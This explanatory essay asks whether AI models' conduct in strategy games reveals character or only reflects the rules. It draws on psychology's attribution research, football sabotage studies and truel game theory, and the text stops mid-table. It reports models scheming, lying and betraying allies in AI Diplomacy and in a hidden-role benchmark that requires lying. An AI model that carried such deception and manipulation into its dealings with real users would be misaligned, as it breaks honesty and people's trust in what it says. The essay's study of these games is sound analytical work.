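# Telling an AI Model's Disposition from the Incentives of the Game It Plays

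## Why conduct in a game does not by itself show character

Developers, researchers and journalists now often have large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play strategy games against one another. Some use board games such as Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances on a map of Europe. Others use short games from economics in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. These contests measure how well models play, and observers also use them to describe the models' characters, calling one treacherous and another peaceable. But a game's rules reward some conduct and penalize other conduct, whoever is playing, so a betrayal may reflect the player's character, the rules, or both.

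A well-known example is *AI Diplomacy*, which the online publication Every launched in June 2025. Alex Duffy, who built it, entered 18 models, seven to a game, and wrote that their play "revealed new layers to their personalities": OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated, while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes a game in which o3 led a coalition to stop Germany when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win, secretly kept Germany from elimination, and took the victory itself at the last moment. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) went further and promised to show how different models would pursue diplomacy and war.

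The rules account for some of this. The map has 34 supply centers, the territories that count toward victory, and the first power to own 18 wins. Two allies cannot both own 18, so an ally who wants to win must at some point stop helping. Starting positions may matter too. Every noticed that DeepSeek's R1 tended to change personality with the country it played. Firstpost compared R1's threats to the style of China's "wolf warrior" diplomats, which attributes them to the country where the model was made. That reading is doubtful if R1's manner changed with its place on the board.

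### Points, places and seats

A word like "ruthless" mixes a player's own tendencies with the rewards on offer, so it helps to have separate terms. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way that a player carries from one game to another. It can be conditional, so a player who never attacks first may still have a disposition to attack an ally who attacks it. An *incentive* is what the rules make it worthwhile for a player to do, given the goal it has received. A *payoff* is the points, or other measure of success, that a player gets from an outcome. The *absolute payoff* is the player's own total. The *relative payoff* is the player's success compared with that of the other players, as in a ranking, so a rival's loss counts as a gain. A *seat* is a player's starting position, such as a country on the map or a place in the order of play.

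Switching from absolute to relative payoff can alone reverse a player's choice. Suppose Anna and Ben play once, and Anna chooses between two options.

| Option | Anna's points | Ben's points | Anna's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Y | 8 | 3 | +5 |

If Anna's goal is to collect points, she takes X, because 10 is more than 8. If her goal is to finish first, she takes Y, because X would leave her behind Ben. Neither choice requires any feeling about Ben. But an onlooker who saw only that she took Y would see her give up two points so that Ben gets nine fewer, and might well call it spite.

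Psychologists use choices much like Anna's to classify people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments, describes one such instrument, the Triple-Dominance Measure, which classes people as prosocial, individualist or competitive. The method makes sense when nobody has told the participants what to aim for, because their answers then have to come from what they care about. When a ranking sets the aim, the competitor's answer is the correct one, and a prosocial person who accepts the aim will give it too.

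### Five influences on one move

What a player does depends on at least five things:

*choice = f(values, goal, rules and seat, beliefs about opponents, skill)*

A player's moves depend partly on its values, meaning what it cares about of its own accord, including how others fare. They also depend on the goal it has been given, which for a language model usually comes in the written instructions at the start. The rules and the player's role determine which moves are possible and what rewards they bring. Beliefs matter too, because a player who expects an attack may strike first with no wish to harm anyone. So does skill, because a player can only take an opportunity it notices. A model that never betrays an ally may be loyal, or it may be too weak a planner to see when betrayal would benefit it, and the record of its moves can look the same either way.

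An observer who sees one move, and knows the game's rules and goal, still does not know the player's values, beliefs or skill. Many combinations of the three could have produced the same move, and mathematical work on inferring values from conduct describes this limit precisely.

Strong incentives make this worse, because they can hide large differences in values. Suppose Anna and a third player, Carl, take turns in the same seat opposite Ben, with the same options X and Y. Anna is kind, and each point Ben gets is worth half a point to her. Carl dislikes Ben, and each point Ben gets is worth minus half a point to him. When points count, Anna values X at 10 + 6 = 16 and Y at 8 + 1.5 = 9.5. Carl values X at 10 − 6 = 4 and Y at 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Now suppose the rule changes so that points only decide who comes first, and first place is worth 100 to either of them.

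| What counts | Anna: X | Anna: Y | Carl: X | Carl: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 16 | 9.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| First place only | 6 | 101.5 | −6 | 98.5 |

Under the points rule, Anna takes X and Carl takes Y, so their choices reveal their different values, but under the first-place rule both take Y. The prize doesn't have to be large, since anything above 4.5 is enough to make Anna switch. Someone who watched only the contest for first place could not tell the kind player from the hostile one.

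### The assigned essay

People tend to read character into conduct even when they know that someone else dictated it. The classic demonstration is *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), in which 51 Duke University students read a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written for a political science exam by a student elsewhere. About half saw an exam question that let the writer choose whether to defend or criticize Castro. The rest saw a question that assigned a side, and an essay that took that side. Each student then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely against Castro) to 70 (extremely in favor).

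| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Readers allowed for the assignment only in part. The gap in the bottom row was half as large as the gap under free choice, but it would have been about zero if readers had treated an assigned essay as no evidence of the writer's views. Their estimates also varied far more for the assigned pro-Castro essay than for any other, apparently because some readers took it at face value and others almost ignored it.

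Jones and Harris worried that some readers had missed the instruction or doubted the story, so they ran the experiment again with 97 students and a more familiar setting, the opening statement for a college debate. The gap for assigned statements was still 17.6 points. These readers had understood the setup. On a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, those who read an assigned pro-Castro statement rated the debater's freedom at about 2. Some had first written an assigned essay themselves, but this made no systematic difference to their judgments.

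In a third experiment, Jones and Harris switched to taped speeches about racial segregation. Listeners heard the speaker, who had either a Northern or a Southern accent, being given a list of arguments, so they would know he had not needed to think of them himself. They then rated his own attitude on a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against). They rated the Northerner at 59.7 after an assigned speech for segregation and 89.5 after an assigned speech against it. They rated the Southerner at 47.9 and 73.2, respectively.

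This may be less of a mistake than retellings of the study suggest. Jones and Harris pointed out that a speaker could have refused, and that even in the third experiment he was free to select and arrange his arguments. A fluent defense of Castro might therefore be some evidence of sympathy, or at least of familiarity with the case. Jones and Harris would have expected no gap if the speaker had only read out a text that someone handed him. They concluded that observers do take constraints into account, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

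The effect held up when Klein and colleagues tested it on 7,197 people with essays on the death penalty. Participants learned after reading the essay that the writer had not chosen the side. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (for), they still placed the writer of the favorable essay at 11.0 and the writer of the opposing essay at 4.5. The gap was larger among participants who found the essay more persuasive. This is a problem for anyone who judges language models by their play, because a model that writes well will argue persuasively for whatever role it has to play, and readers may mistake its skill for conviction.

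Some AI games are designed much like the assigned essay. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of hidden roles. Each player learns at the start whether it is on the good or evil team, and the evil players have to invent a story that keeps suspicion off their leader. A lie from an evil player is therefore no evidence about whether that model would lie if it had a free choice. Patel mainly uses the matches to judge abilities such as bluffing on the spot and conspiring in secret, for which they are much better evidence.

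### Kelley's covariation test

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley described how a careful observer could do better than the essay readers by looking at what varies along with the conduct. Suppose a model attacks its ally on the last turn of a game. The observer should find out what other players do in the same situation, which Kelley called consensus. If nearly all of them attack, the situation is the more likely cause. The observer should also find out what this model does in other situations, which Kelley called distinctiveness. If it attacks allies early and late, and even when it gains nothing by it, the cause is probably in the model. Finally, the same model should face the same situation several times to test what Kelley called consistency, since one attack in ten repetitions may be little more than chance.

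The evidence can also be mixed. For example, this model might be the only one that attacks, and it might do so only on the last turn. The conduct is then specific to this model in this kind of situation, so neither "treacherous model" nor "the rules made it happen" describes it. Personality psychologists argued over such cases for decades.

### Traits and if-then profiles

Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, looks back on the debate his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* set off over whether the person or the situation explains more of what people do. Researchers had assumed that a conscientious or sociable person would be more so than others nearly everywhere, but they repeatedly found less consistency than they expected. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb published a study of how outgoing 51 boys at a summer camp were in 21 situations. The average correlation from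 one situation to another was about 0.14, so a boy who talked a great deal at meals was hardly more likely than the rest to seek company elsewhere. Many psychologists read Mischel's book as an attack on the whole idea of personality, and the debate continued through the 1970s and early 1980s.

Defenders of traits rightly replied that stable differences do appear when a person's behavior is averaged over enough situations. Some people are more punctual or more sociable on the whole. Mischel accepted this but thought that averaging lost important information. Two people can be equally aggressive overall, yet one bullies those he has power over and is friendly to those who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Their averages match, but anyone who knew them could tell them apart. A betrayal rate averaged over many games could hide the same kind of difference between two models.

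Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at another summer camp to find out whether such patterns last. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child responded to five situations, including teasing or a friendly approach by another child and a warning from an adult. The researchers subtracted the typical response of all the children in each situation, then compared each child's remaining profile on one set of occasions with the same child's profile on another. If the profiles were only noise, the average correlation between them would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less so than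 average when another child approached in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive when others were friendly.

Mischel and Shoda call these patterns "if-then" profiles, and the patterns are the reason for counting conditional tendencies as dispositions. The correlations are moderate and come from a treatment camp for children with behavior problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groups. Later research on adults also attributes much of the variation in behavior to the situation. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically account for 20 to 40% of the variation in how they express the main personality traits. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) models behavior as *Y = τ + s(X) + ε*, a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise.

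Whether language models have stable levels or stable profiles is a separate empirical question. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many moral tests for models assume stable values or traits, an assumption Mischel questioned for people.

### Three comparisons

One comparison that Kelley's test and the if-then profiles suggest is to have the same model play a game under different rules. If the model stops betraying allies once second place earns points, the old scoring rule was at least partly why it betrayed them. Conduct that stays the same may reflect a disposition, but it may also persist because both sets of rules reward it.

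Another comparison puts different models in the same seat, with the same rules and goal. If they act differently over many repetitions against the same opponents, the rules alone cannot explain the difference. It could come from their values, but it could also come from their skill or beliefs. For example, the model that attacks may be the only one that noticed the opportunity.

The third comparison uses *payoff-neutral choices*, whose options are worth the same to the player under the rules. If Anna and Carl also have an option Z, which gives the chooser 8 points and Ben 7, then Y and Z are equally good when only first place counts, since both win. Anna takes Z, but Carl takes Y, which leaves Ben with 3 points, so they now behave differently in the contest where they had looked identical. Such choices also arise in real games, for instance when a player who can no longer win decides who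 will. An observer still needs to repeat the choice with the options in varying order, because an indifferent player may simply pick the first one listed.

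## Football: the same teams under a new points rule, and different players under the same rules

Professional football (soccer) allows two of these comparisons on a large scale. In the 1990s many leagues changed the number of points for a win, so the same teams played under two sets of incentives. In the big European leagues, players from dozens of countries play under the same rules. In *The beautiful dataset*, a survey of economic research on sport, Palacios-Huerta (2025) argues that sport suits such tests because researchers know the exact rules and what the contestants are trying to achieve.

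### Why contests encourage sabotage

Economists' predictions about the points rule come from tournament theory, which began as a theory of pay. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared paying workers by output with paying them by rank, as when the best of several managers gets a promotion. They showed that if workers are indifferent to risk, both methods can produce the same efficient result.

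In 1989 Edward Lazear described a drawback. As del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) explain in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, he predicted that when rewards depend only on relative performance, larger rewards lead people to reduce their rivals' output. A simple model shows why. Two workers compete for a promotion, and the winner earns W more than the loser. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, which adds to their own output, and an amount of sabotage, s, which subtracts from the other's. Worker 1's lead is then:

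*lead = (e₁ − s₂) − (e₂ − s₁) + luck = (e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) + luck*

One unit of sabotage adds as much to worker 1's lead as one unit of effort. Each is worth W times the increase in the chance of winning it brings, so a worker keeps adding both until the next unit costs more than that. If W goes up, so do effort and sabotage. If the firm instead pays each worker for their own output, s₁ has no effect on worker 1's pay, and the reason for sabotage disappears. Like Anna's choice when only first place counted, this sabotage requires no ill will.

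### Three points for a win

Football leagues rank teams by points, and a win used to earn two, a draw one and a defeat none. England raised a win to three points in 1981, and Spain and other European countries followed in 1995. The change was meant to encourage attacking play, but it also made a lead more valuable.

| Score before the goal | What happens | Effect on the team's points, old rule | New rule |
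|---|---|---|---|
| Level | It scores | +1 | +2 |
| Level | It concedes | −1 | −1 |
| One goal ahead | It concedes | −1 | −2 |
| One goal behind | It scores | +1 | +1 |

A team that is level gains twice as much as before from scoring. But a team that is one goal ahead also loses twice as much if the opponent equalizes, so it has a stronger reason to stop the opponent, whether by legal defending or by fouling.

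Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences. Play might have changed in those years for other reasons, such as stricter referees or new tactics, so they also looked at the same teams in a competition where the incentives had stayed the same. Suppose a team's fouls rose from 15 to 18 per match in the league and from 15 to 16 in the other competition (these numbers are invented). One of the three extra league fouls would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the new rule is two fouls per match.

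They found that teams put more effort into attack, as the rule's designers had hoped. But sabotage also increased substantially, and the total number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts on goal. The change also reduced attendance.

The extra fouling appeared only in the league, where the reward had changed. A club takes its players and their habits into every competition it enters, so if these clubs had become more cynical in general, they should have fouled more in both competitions. An observer who watched only the league might have mistaken their response to the new rule for a change of character.

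Del Corral and colleagues objected to the choice of seasons, 1994/95 and 1998/99, because many players had moved on by the second season and because FIFA, the international federation, made tackles from behind punishable by dismissal in 1998. The tackling rule applied in both competitions, so its effect should largely cancel out in a difference-in-differences. For their own study, they compared two adjacent seasons of Spain's top division, 1994/95 and 1995/96, whose squads were much more alike. They counted red cards, which send a player off and leave the team a player short, and recorded whether the team was winning at the time.

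| Red cards per match | 1994/95 (two points) | 1995/96 (three points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that were losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Teams that were level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Teams that were winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Red cards for winning teams almost doubled, while those for losing teams fell. The pattern was the same in a statistical model that controlled for the teams, the referee, the minute and earlier dismissals. In any given minute, a winning team was 0.05 percentage points less likely than a level team to get a red card under the old rule, and 0.04 points more likely under the new one. Del Corral and colleagues found no significant difference between the seasons when they left the score out of the model, because the changes for winning and losing teams offset each other.

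This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The two seasons had 380 and 462 matches, so the figures for winning teams rest on roughly 27 and 60 red cards. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but other differences between the seasons could have contributed, and this study had no second competition as a control. Its significance tests also treat each season as one cluster of related observations, which makes them unreliable because there are only two clusters. The main reason to believe the result is that it agrees with Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's, which came from a different design.

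A team's strength also affects how it responds to incentives. Del Corral and colleagues cite research on Portugal, where favorites scored more goals after the points rule changed, but weaker teams defended more and scored less. In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) found that favorites in German professional football won more tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls. They expected this because a stronger team gains more from ordinary good play and so has less reason to foul. A team's foul count therefore partly reflects how good its opponents are.

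### Civil war and yellow cards

Players can still behave differently under the same rules. In *Civil War Exposure and Violence*, Miguel, Saiegh and Satyanath (2011) examined whether men from countries with more civil war play more violently than other men in the same leagues. Their data cover the 2004/05 and 2005/06 seasons in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and in the Champions League, Europe's main club competition. The sample has 5,035 player-seasons (one player in one season) and players from 70 countries. For each country, they counted the years of civil war between 1980 and 2005.

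They measured violence mainly by yellow cards, the formal warnings referees give for serious fouls and other misconduct. The measure is imperfect, but referees in Italy's top division gave nearly three quarters of their yellow cards for violent fouls. The statistical model accounted for age, position, number of appearances, goals, market value, league and region of the world. Because it included region, it mostly compared players from neighboring countries, such as two African countries with different histories.

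Players from countries with more civil war received more cards. An additional standard deviation of civil war, between four and five years, was associated with 3.6% more yellow cards. The association remained when the researchers compared players within the same team, and when they controlled for national income or the rule of law. Civil war was unrelated to the number of goals a player scored, so it does not seem to be a marker for playing style in general.

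However, the effect is small. The average player received 2.43 yellow cards a season, so a 3.6% increase is about one extra card every eleven seasons. The league mattered far more, as the model's estimates imply that a player in Spain received about 72% more yellow cards than an otherwise similar player in England, whether because Spanish referees were stricter or because teams there played differently. There may well be a disposition here, but comparing a player in Spain with one in England would mostly measure the effect of the league.

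The source of such a disposition is also unclear. Miguel and colleagues did not know what any individual player had lived through, and many players had probably been abroad during the fighting. A country might also have a long-standing tolerance of violence that leads to both civil wars and rough football. To check this, the researchers separated wars before a player's birth from wars after it. Only the later wars were clearly associated with cards, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two associations differed.

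### What the referee adds

Cards depend on both what a player did and what the referee decided to punish. *Favoritism and Referee Bias in European Soccer* cites evidence from American professional basketball that officials call more fouls on players of a different race. Miguel and colleagues tried to rule out referee bias with their region terms and a check for foreign players, but they did not compare players under the same referee.

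Caruso, Di Domizio and Savage (2015), in *Hic Sunt Leones!*, made that kind of comparison, though for national teams. They collected 1,088 matches from World Cups, Olympic Games and other international tournaments between 1994 and 2012 to test whether matches were more aggressive when the two countries differed more in power, trade, religion and similar respects. Their main measure of aggression was a count of cards, weighted by type. The table shows some of the estimates from the 675 matches with complete data, before and after they added a separate term for each referee.

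| Change in the weighted card count | Without referee terms | With referee terms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap in national power, compared with none | +30% | 0% |
| Largest possible gap in trade, compared with none | +34% | −7% (not significant) |
| Each team whose country had fought a war since 1946 | +10% | 0% |
| Knockout match, compared with a group match | +27% | +32% |

With the referee terms, the model compares each referee's matches only with that referee's other matches. In that comparison, the national differences no longer predicted cards. Matches between very unequal countries had apparently produced more cards because their referees gave more cards in general. The effect of a knockout match, in which the loser leaves the tournament, remained.

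Caruso and colleagues instead think that national tensions are real and that referees are good at keeping them under control. That is possible, but differences in how strict the referees are would be enough to produce the same figures. The apparent national disposition would then be an artifact of the measurement. The same could happen when a language model decides which moves in a game count as betrayals.

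This does not refute the civil-war study. A club player meets many referees in a season, so the strictness of any one matters less. Many referees handled only a few of the international matches, which makes comparisons within their records imprecise. But Caruso and colleagues also mention a study of the Copa Libertadores, a South American competition, that found no significant effect of nationality on violent play. The evidence linking civil war to cards is therefore only suggestive.

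### Players who foul back

A count of cards or fouls also leaves out what provoked them. In *Cross-cultural differences in retaliation*, Alain Schläpfer studied how players respond to being fouled, using data on 230,113 fouls from three seasons in nine professional leagues in Europe and the Americas. The study counts it as retaliation when a fouled player later fouls the same opponent in the same game. To measure how much a culture values revenge, Schläpfer used a folklore database that records how often revenge appears in each culture's stories, for example when animals avenge a friend whom humans killed.

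Players from cultures with more revenge stories were more likely to retaliate but did not commit more fouls overall, according to *Player Retaliation and Referee Sanctioning in Association Football*, a summary from Stanford University's CDDRL research center. Stories about violence in general did not predict retaliation. The tendency to retaliate is a conditional disposition, like Mischel and Shoda's if-then profiles, and foul totals alone would not reveal it.

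Incentives affected retaliation too. Players retaliated most early in a game, when a reputation for hitting back has the most time to help them. They retaliated less if the referee had already given the offender a yellow card. Retaliation also discouraged further fouls, but only when the offender came from a culture that also values revenge. Yellow cards were about three times as effective as retaliation. Schläpfer doubts that anger explains the pattern, because players did not become less likely to retaliate after halftime, when they had had time to calm down.

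The main limitation is again that the data contain only fouls the referee called, so a player who responds to an insult or an unseen kick appears to have started the trouble.

### Rules that reward losing

In all these cases a team still wanted to win, and the rules affected how roughly it played. Some rules, though, give a team a reason to lose. *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) gives an example with four teams, A, B, C and D, that play in two leagues at once. The winner of each league qualifies for an international competition. If one team wins both leagues, the spare place goes to the runner-up in League 1.

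Suppose A has won League 1 and B has finished second. In League 2, only the match between A and B remains, and either A or C will finish first.

| Last match in League 2 | Winner of League 1 | Winner of League 2 | Teams that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| B loses to A | A | A | A and B |
| B beats A | A | C | A and C |

B qualifies only if it loses. A win normally helps a team because it raises the team's own position and lowers its opponent's. Here B needs its opponent to do well, because A's second title frees a place for B.

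Dagaev and Sonin proved that the problem is general. It applies to any set of two or more leagues with the same teams, in which each team plays every other and the best in each league qualify. If there are enough teams and better results always mean a higher rank, some combination of results will make a team better off losing, whatever rule is used to hand out the spare places. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it happens often.

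Most European countries used a league and a knockout cup rather than two leagues, and the problem can be fixed in that format. It arose because the losing cup finalist got a place in Europe's second-tier competition if the cup winner had already qualified for the Champions League. In May 2012, a different cup final result could have left Lokomotiv Moscow needing to lose its last league match to qualify for Europe. Giving spare places to the next team in the league solves the problem. In *World Cup football and game theory* (2013), Dagaev and Sonin report that UEFA, the European football federation, had announced that it would stop giving places to losing cup finalists from 2015.

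The best-known real case is a qualifying match for the 1994 Caribbean Cup between Barbados and Grenada. Barbados had to win by at least two goals to advance, and Grenada would advance if it lost by only one. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams would play up to 30 minutes of extra time. The first goal in extra time would end the match and count as two goals.

Barbados needed to win by two goals, and it led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1 Barbados was winning the match but going out of the tournament. It could try to score again in the few minutes left, or put the ball into its own net. An own goal would make the score 2–2 and lead to another half hour of play, in which a single goal would count as a two-goal win.

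By a rough calculation, the own goal raised Barbados's chance of scoring the goal it needed from about 4% to about 29%. This assumes that each team scores an average of 1.3 goals per 90 minutes, at random times. With three minutes left, the chance that Barbados scores is 1 − e^(−1.3 × 3/90), or about 4%. The chance that either team scores in 30 minutes of extra time is 1 − e^(−2.6 × 30/90), or about 58%, and Barbados would score first in half of those cases.

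Barbados scored the own goal in the 87th minute. Grenada now needed a goal in either net, because it would advance with a 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat. Its players tried to score in their own net, and Barbados divided its team to defend both goals. The score stayed level until Barbados scored in extra time and advanced. FIFA did not punish Barbados. Both teams tried to score against themselves within minutes of each other, which is strong evidence that the rules were responsible, though someone who saw only the own goal would suspect a bribe.

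Less unusual rules can also make losing attractive. In many tournaments, the top two teams in each group advance to knockout matches with pairings set in advance. If a weak team has unexpectedly won the neighboring group, another team may benefit from finishing second in its own group and playing that weak team. Csató (2024), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, simulated the 2022 World Cup and estimated about a 25% chance of such an opportunity in the last round of group matches. When Thailand played Indonesia in a 1998 tournament, both teams had already qualified for the knockout stage and preferred to finish second. An Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal, and FIFA banned him from international football for life.

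Players rarely make it so obvious. *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over* (Csató, 2019) describes a match between Poland and Russia at the 2014 European handball championship. Poland had to win to stay in the tournament, but teams kept only their results against others who advanced. If Poland won by more than three goals, Serbia might advance instead of Russia, and Poland would then lose the two points from this win. Poland led by five goals with eight minutes left and won by two. Serbia lost its own match later that evening and was eliminated. The score doesn't show whether the Polish players eased off on purpose or Russia played better at the end.

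## Three-way duels and kingmakers

In a game with three or more players, each player has to decide whom to attack, a choice that doesn't arise with only two. If the rules remove players until one is left, the weaker ones may attack the strongest even though no player likes or dislikes another. The simplest example is a duel among three people, which the economist Martin Shubik named a *truel*.

### The best shot wins least

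A, B and C take turns firing, in that order, until only one is left. A hits one time in three, B two times in three, and C always. All three know these figures. Each may fire at either opponent or into the air, and each wants only to be the last one left. Futility Closet (2010) gives this version from David Silverman's 1971 book *Your Move*. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces the puzzle to 1946 and notes that the players customarily fire at one another's balloons.

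The solution starts from the end, when two players remain. Suppose A faces B and fires first. A hits at once with probability 1/3. If A misses and B then misses too, they are back where they started, so A's chance of winning, *x*, satisfies:

*x = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)x*, which gives *x = 3/7*

If B fires first, A has to survive that shot, so A's chance of winning is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against C, who never misses, a player gets one shot at most. When firing first, A wins that duel 1/3 of the time and B wins 2/3 of the time. Neither can win when C fires first.

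Suppose all three are still in and it is C's turn. C will hit whomever C chooses, and the remaining opponent then gets one shot at C. C would rather face A's shot than B's, so C fires at B. B therefore has to fire at C on the turn before, because otherwise C will remove B next.

If A opens by firing into the air, B hits C with probability 2/3, and A then has the first shot against B. Otherwise C removes B, and A has one shot at C. A's chance of winning is therefore:

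*2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63*

The same method gives the other results.

| A's first shot | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 25/63 (39.7%) | 24/63 (38.1%) | 14/63 (22.2%) |
| At C | 59/189 (31.2%) | 102/189 (54.0%) | 28/189 (14.8%) |
| At B | 50/189 (26.5%) | 48/189 (25.4%) | 91/189 (48.1%) |

*Truel, or duel among three opponents*, a worked example for the programming language SWI-Prolog, gives the same three figures for A. Firing at C is a mistake because a hit gives B the next shot and leaves A a 1/7 chance of winning, while a miss leaves A a 25/63 chance. With best play C wins least often, since C survives only if B misses and then A misses too.

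All three players want the same thing, but A fires into the air while B attacks because they differ in accuracy and in their place in the firing order. If A and B swapped both, they would swap conduct as well, so their conduct doesn't show that A is peaceable or B aggressive.

Missing on purpose also takes foresight. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), researchers had copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, play a larger version of the game with hit rates from 35% to 80%. The copies overlooked the option of missing deliberately, even in a position with three players left where it was the best move. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But the copies shot because they lacked skill, and an observer could easily mistake that for aggression.

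### Allies without an agreement

In another version, a random draw decides who fires next. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral calculated each player's chances for every choice of targets when the three hit 50%, 80% and 100% of the time. The table calls these players A, B and C, and C always fires at B.

| A fires at | B fires at | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
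| B | A | 21.7% | 15.5% | 62.8% |
| C | A | 22.9% | 28.8% | 48.3% |
| B | C | 35.1% | 21.4% | 43.5% |
| C | C | 36.2% | 34.8% | 29.0% |

A gains about one percentage point by firing at C rather than B, and B gains about six by firing at C rather than A, whatever the other does. The target matters only if the shot hits, and then the shooter would rather face the weaker opponent. So A and B both fire at C without communicating, and C's chance of winning falls from 62.8% to 29.0%.

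Most of the benefit of each choice goes to the other player. When B is already firing at C and A joins in, A's chance rises by 1.1 points and B's by 13.4. A will fire at B as soon as C is gone, even though joining in could look like generosity or a secret pact.

With more players, the strongest player has even more opponents to fear. Amengual and Toral simulated four-player games and found that the best shooters were the most likely to be eliminated first.

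### Changing the order of fire and the supply of bullets

A random order also changes what A should do in the original game, where A, B and C hit 1/3, 2/3 and all of the time. Hitting C no longer guarantees B the next shot, so A now wins slightly more often by firing at C (7/24, or 29.2%) than by firing into the air (17/60, or 28.3%). The random order also reverses the ranking, as C now wins 9/24 of the time, B 8/24 and A 7/24.

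The best shot's disadvantage therefore depends on the details. In an example from Ferguson, also with random order, players who hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time win 29.6%, 33.3% and 37.0% of the time, respectively. He then lets the players choose their own accuracy, one after another. The first chooses 50%, the second 100%, and the third slightly less than 50%. The first and third choose to be mediocre shots because the rules penalize looking dangerous. These choices give the third player the best chance of winning, about 5/12.

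These effects can also shape the rankings in a league table. Amengual and Toral calculated the results for a large population of players who met in every possible group of three. When the firing order was random, the best shots won the most games. When the worst shot in each group fired first and the best fired last, the most successful players hit about 55% of the time.

The number of bullets and rounds matters too. In 1997 D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams compared many variants in "The Truel," which *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarizes. If nobody ever misses, the order is fixed and each player has one bullet, the first player should fire into the air. That player is then no longer a threat, so the other two fight each other, and two players survive. With unlimited bullets there may be no shooting, because whoever removes one opponent becomes the other's only target. *On the Nash Equilibria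 of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes Donald Knuth's related point that a player who passes gives the opponent no survival reason to shoot back.

This peace depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyzes players who never miss and know the number of rounds in advance. It assumes that each player wants first to survive and second to have as few surviving opponents as possible.

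| How the players fire | Rounds | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | One | One or two |
| In turn | Two or more | One |
| All at once | One | None or one |
| All at once | Two or more | None |

These results are equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Bossert and colleagues also found that all three players could survive if they fired simultaneously and could make binding agreements. The same players with the same preferences could therefore kill one another or all survive, depending on the rules.

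### Players who cannot win but can choose who does

Elimination games often leave one player who cannot win but can influence who does. Nim provides a very small example. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever makes the last move wins. In *Three-player impartial games*, Propp (1998) considers a game that starts with one heap of one counter and one of two, in which Natalie, Oliver and Percival move in that order.

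```
Natalie to move: heaps of 1 and 2
|
|-- takes the heap of 1 ........ Oliver takes both counters
|                                -> Oliver wins
|
|-- takes the heap of 2 ........ Oliver takes the last counter
|                                -> Oliver wins
|
`-- takes 1 from the heap of 2 . Oliver takes 1, Percival takes 1
                                 -> Percival wins
```

Natalie cannot win, but she decides whether Oliver or Percival does. Nobody can force a win here, because any two players can combine to stop the third. Propp found that this is typical of three-player games.

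Edixhoven and Kosters (2018), in *Player preferences in N-player games*, define a *kingmaker* formally. They label each finished game with the number of its winner and then work backward. A position gets a single number if every move from it leads to the same winner, and otherwise gets a list of the results the player to move can choose from. Player 1 is a kingmaker when it is player 1's turn in a position labelled [2, 3].

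They illustrate this with Clobber, in which a player captures an opponent's neighboring token by moving onto it. Suppose four squares in a row hold tokens belonging to players 1, 2, 2 and 3, and player 2 moves first. Player 2 has to capture one of the outer tokens. The owner of the other outer token then captures one of player 2's tokens and wins.

### What settles the kingmaker's choice

The rule that the last player to move wins separates winning from losing but does not rank one loss against another. Edixhoven and Kosters add the assumption that players are selfish, so a player takes a win when one is available and otherwise tries to keep a win possible. They also try a stricter assumption, under which players avoid moves that could lead somewhere worse. On boards of 13 squares, this reduces the number of different game values from 1,441,816 to 14. Neither assumption determines whether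 player 1 prefers a win for player 2 or player 3, which requires a further assumption.

| Added assumption | Natalie's choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The last to move comes first, the one before comes second, and second place counts | Take a whole heap | Oliver |
| She wants revenge on Percival, who moved before her | Take a whole heap | Oliver |
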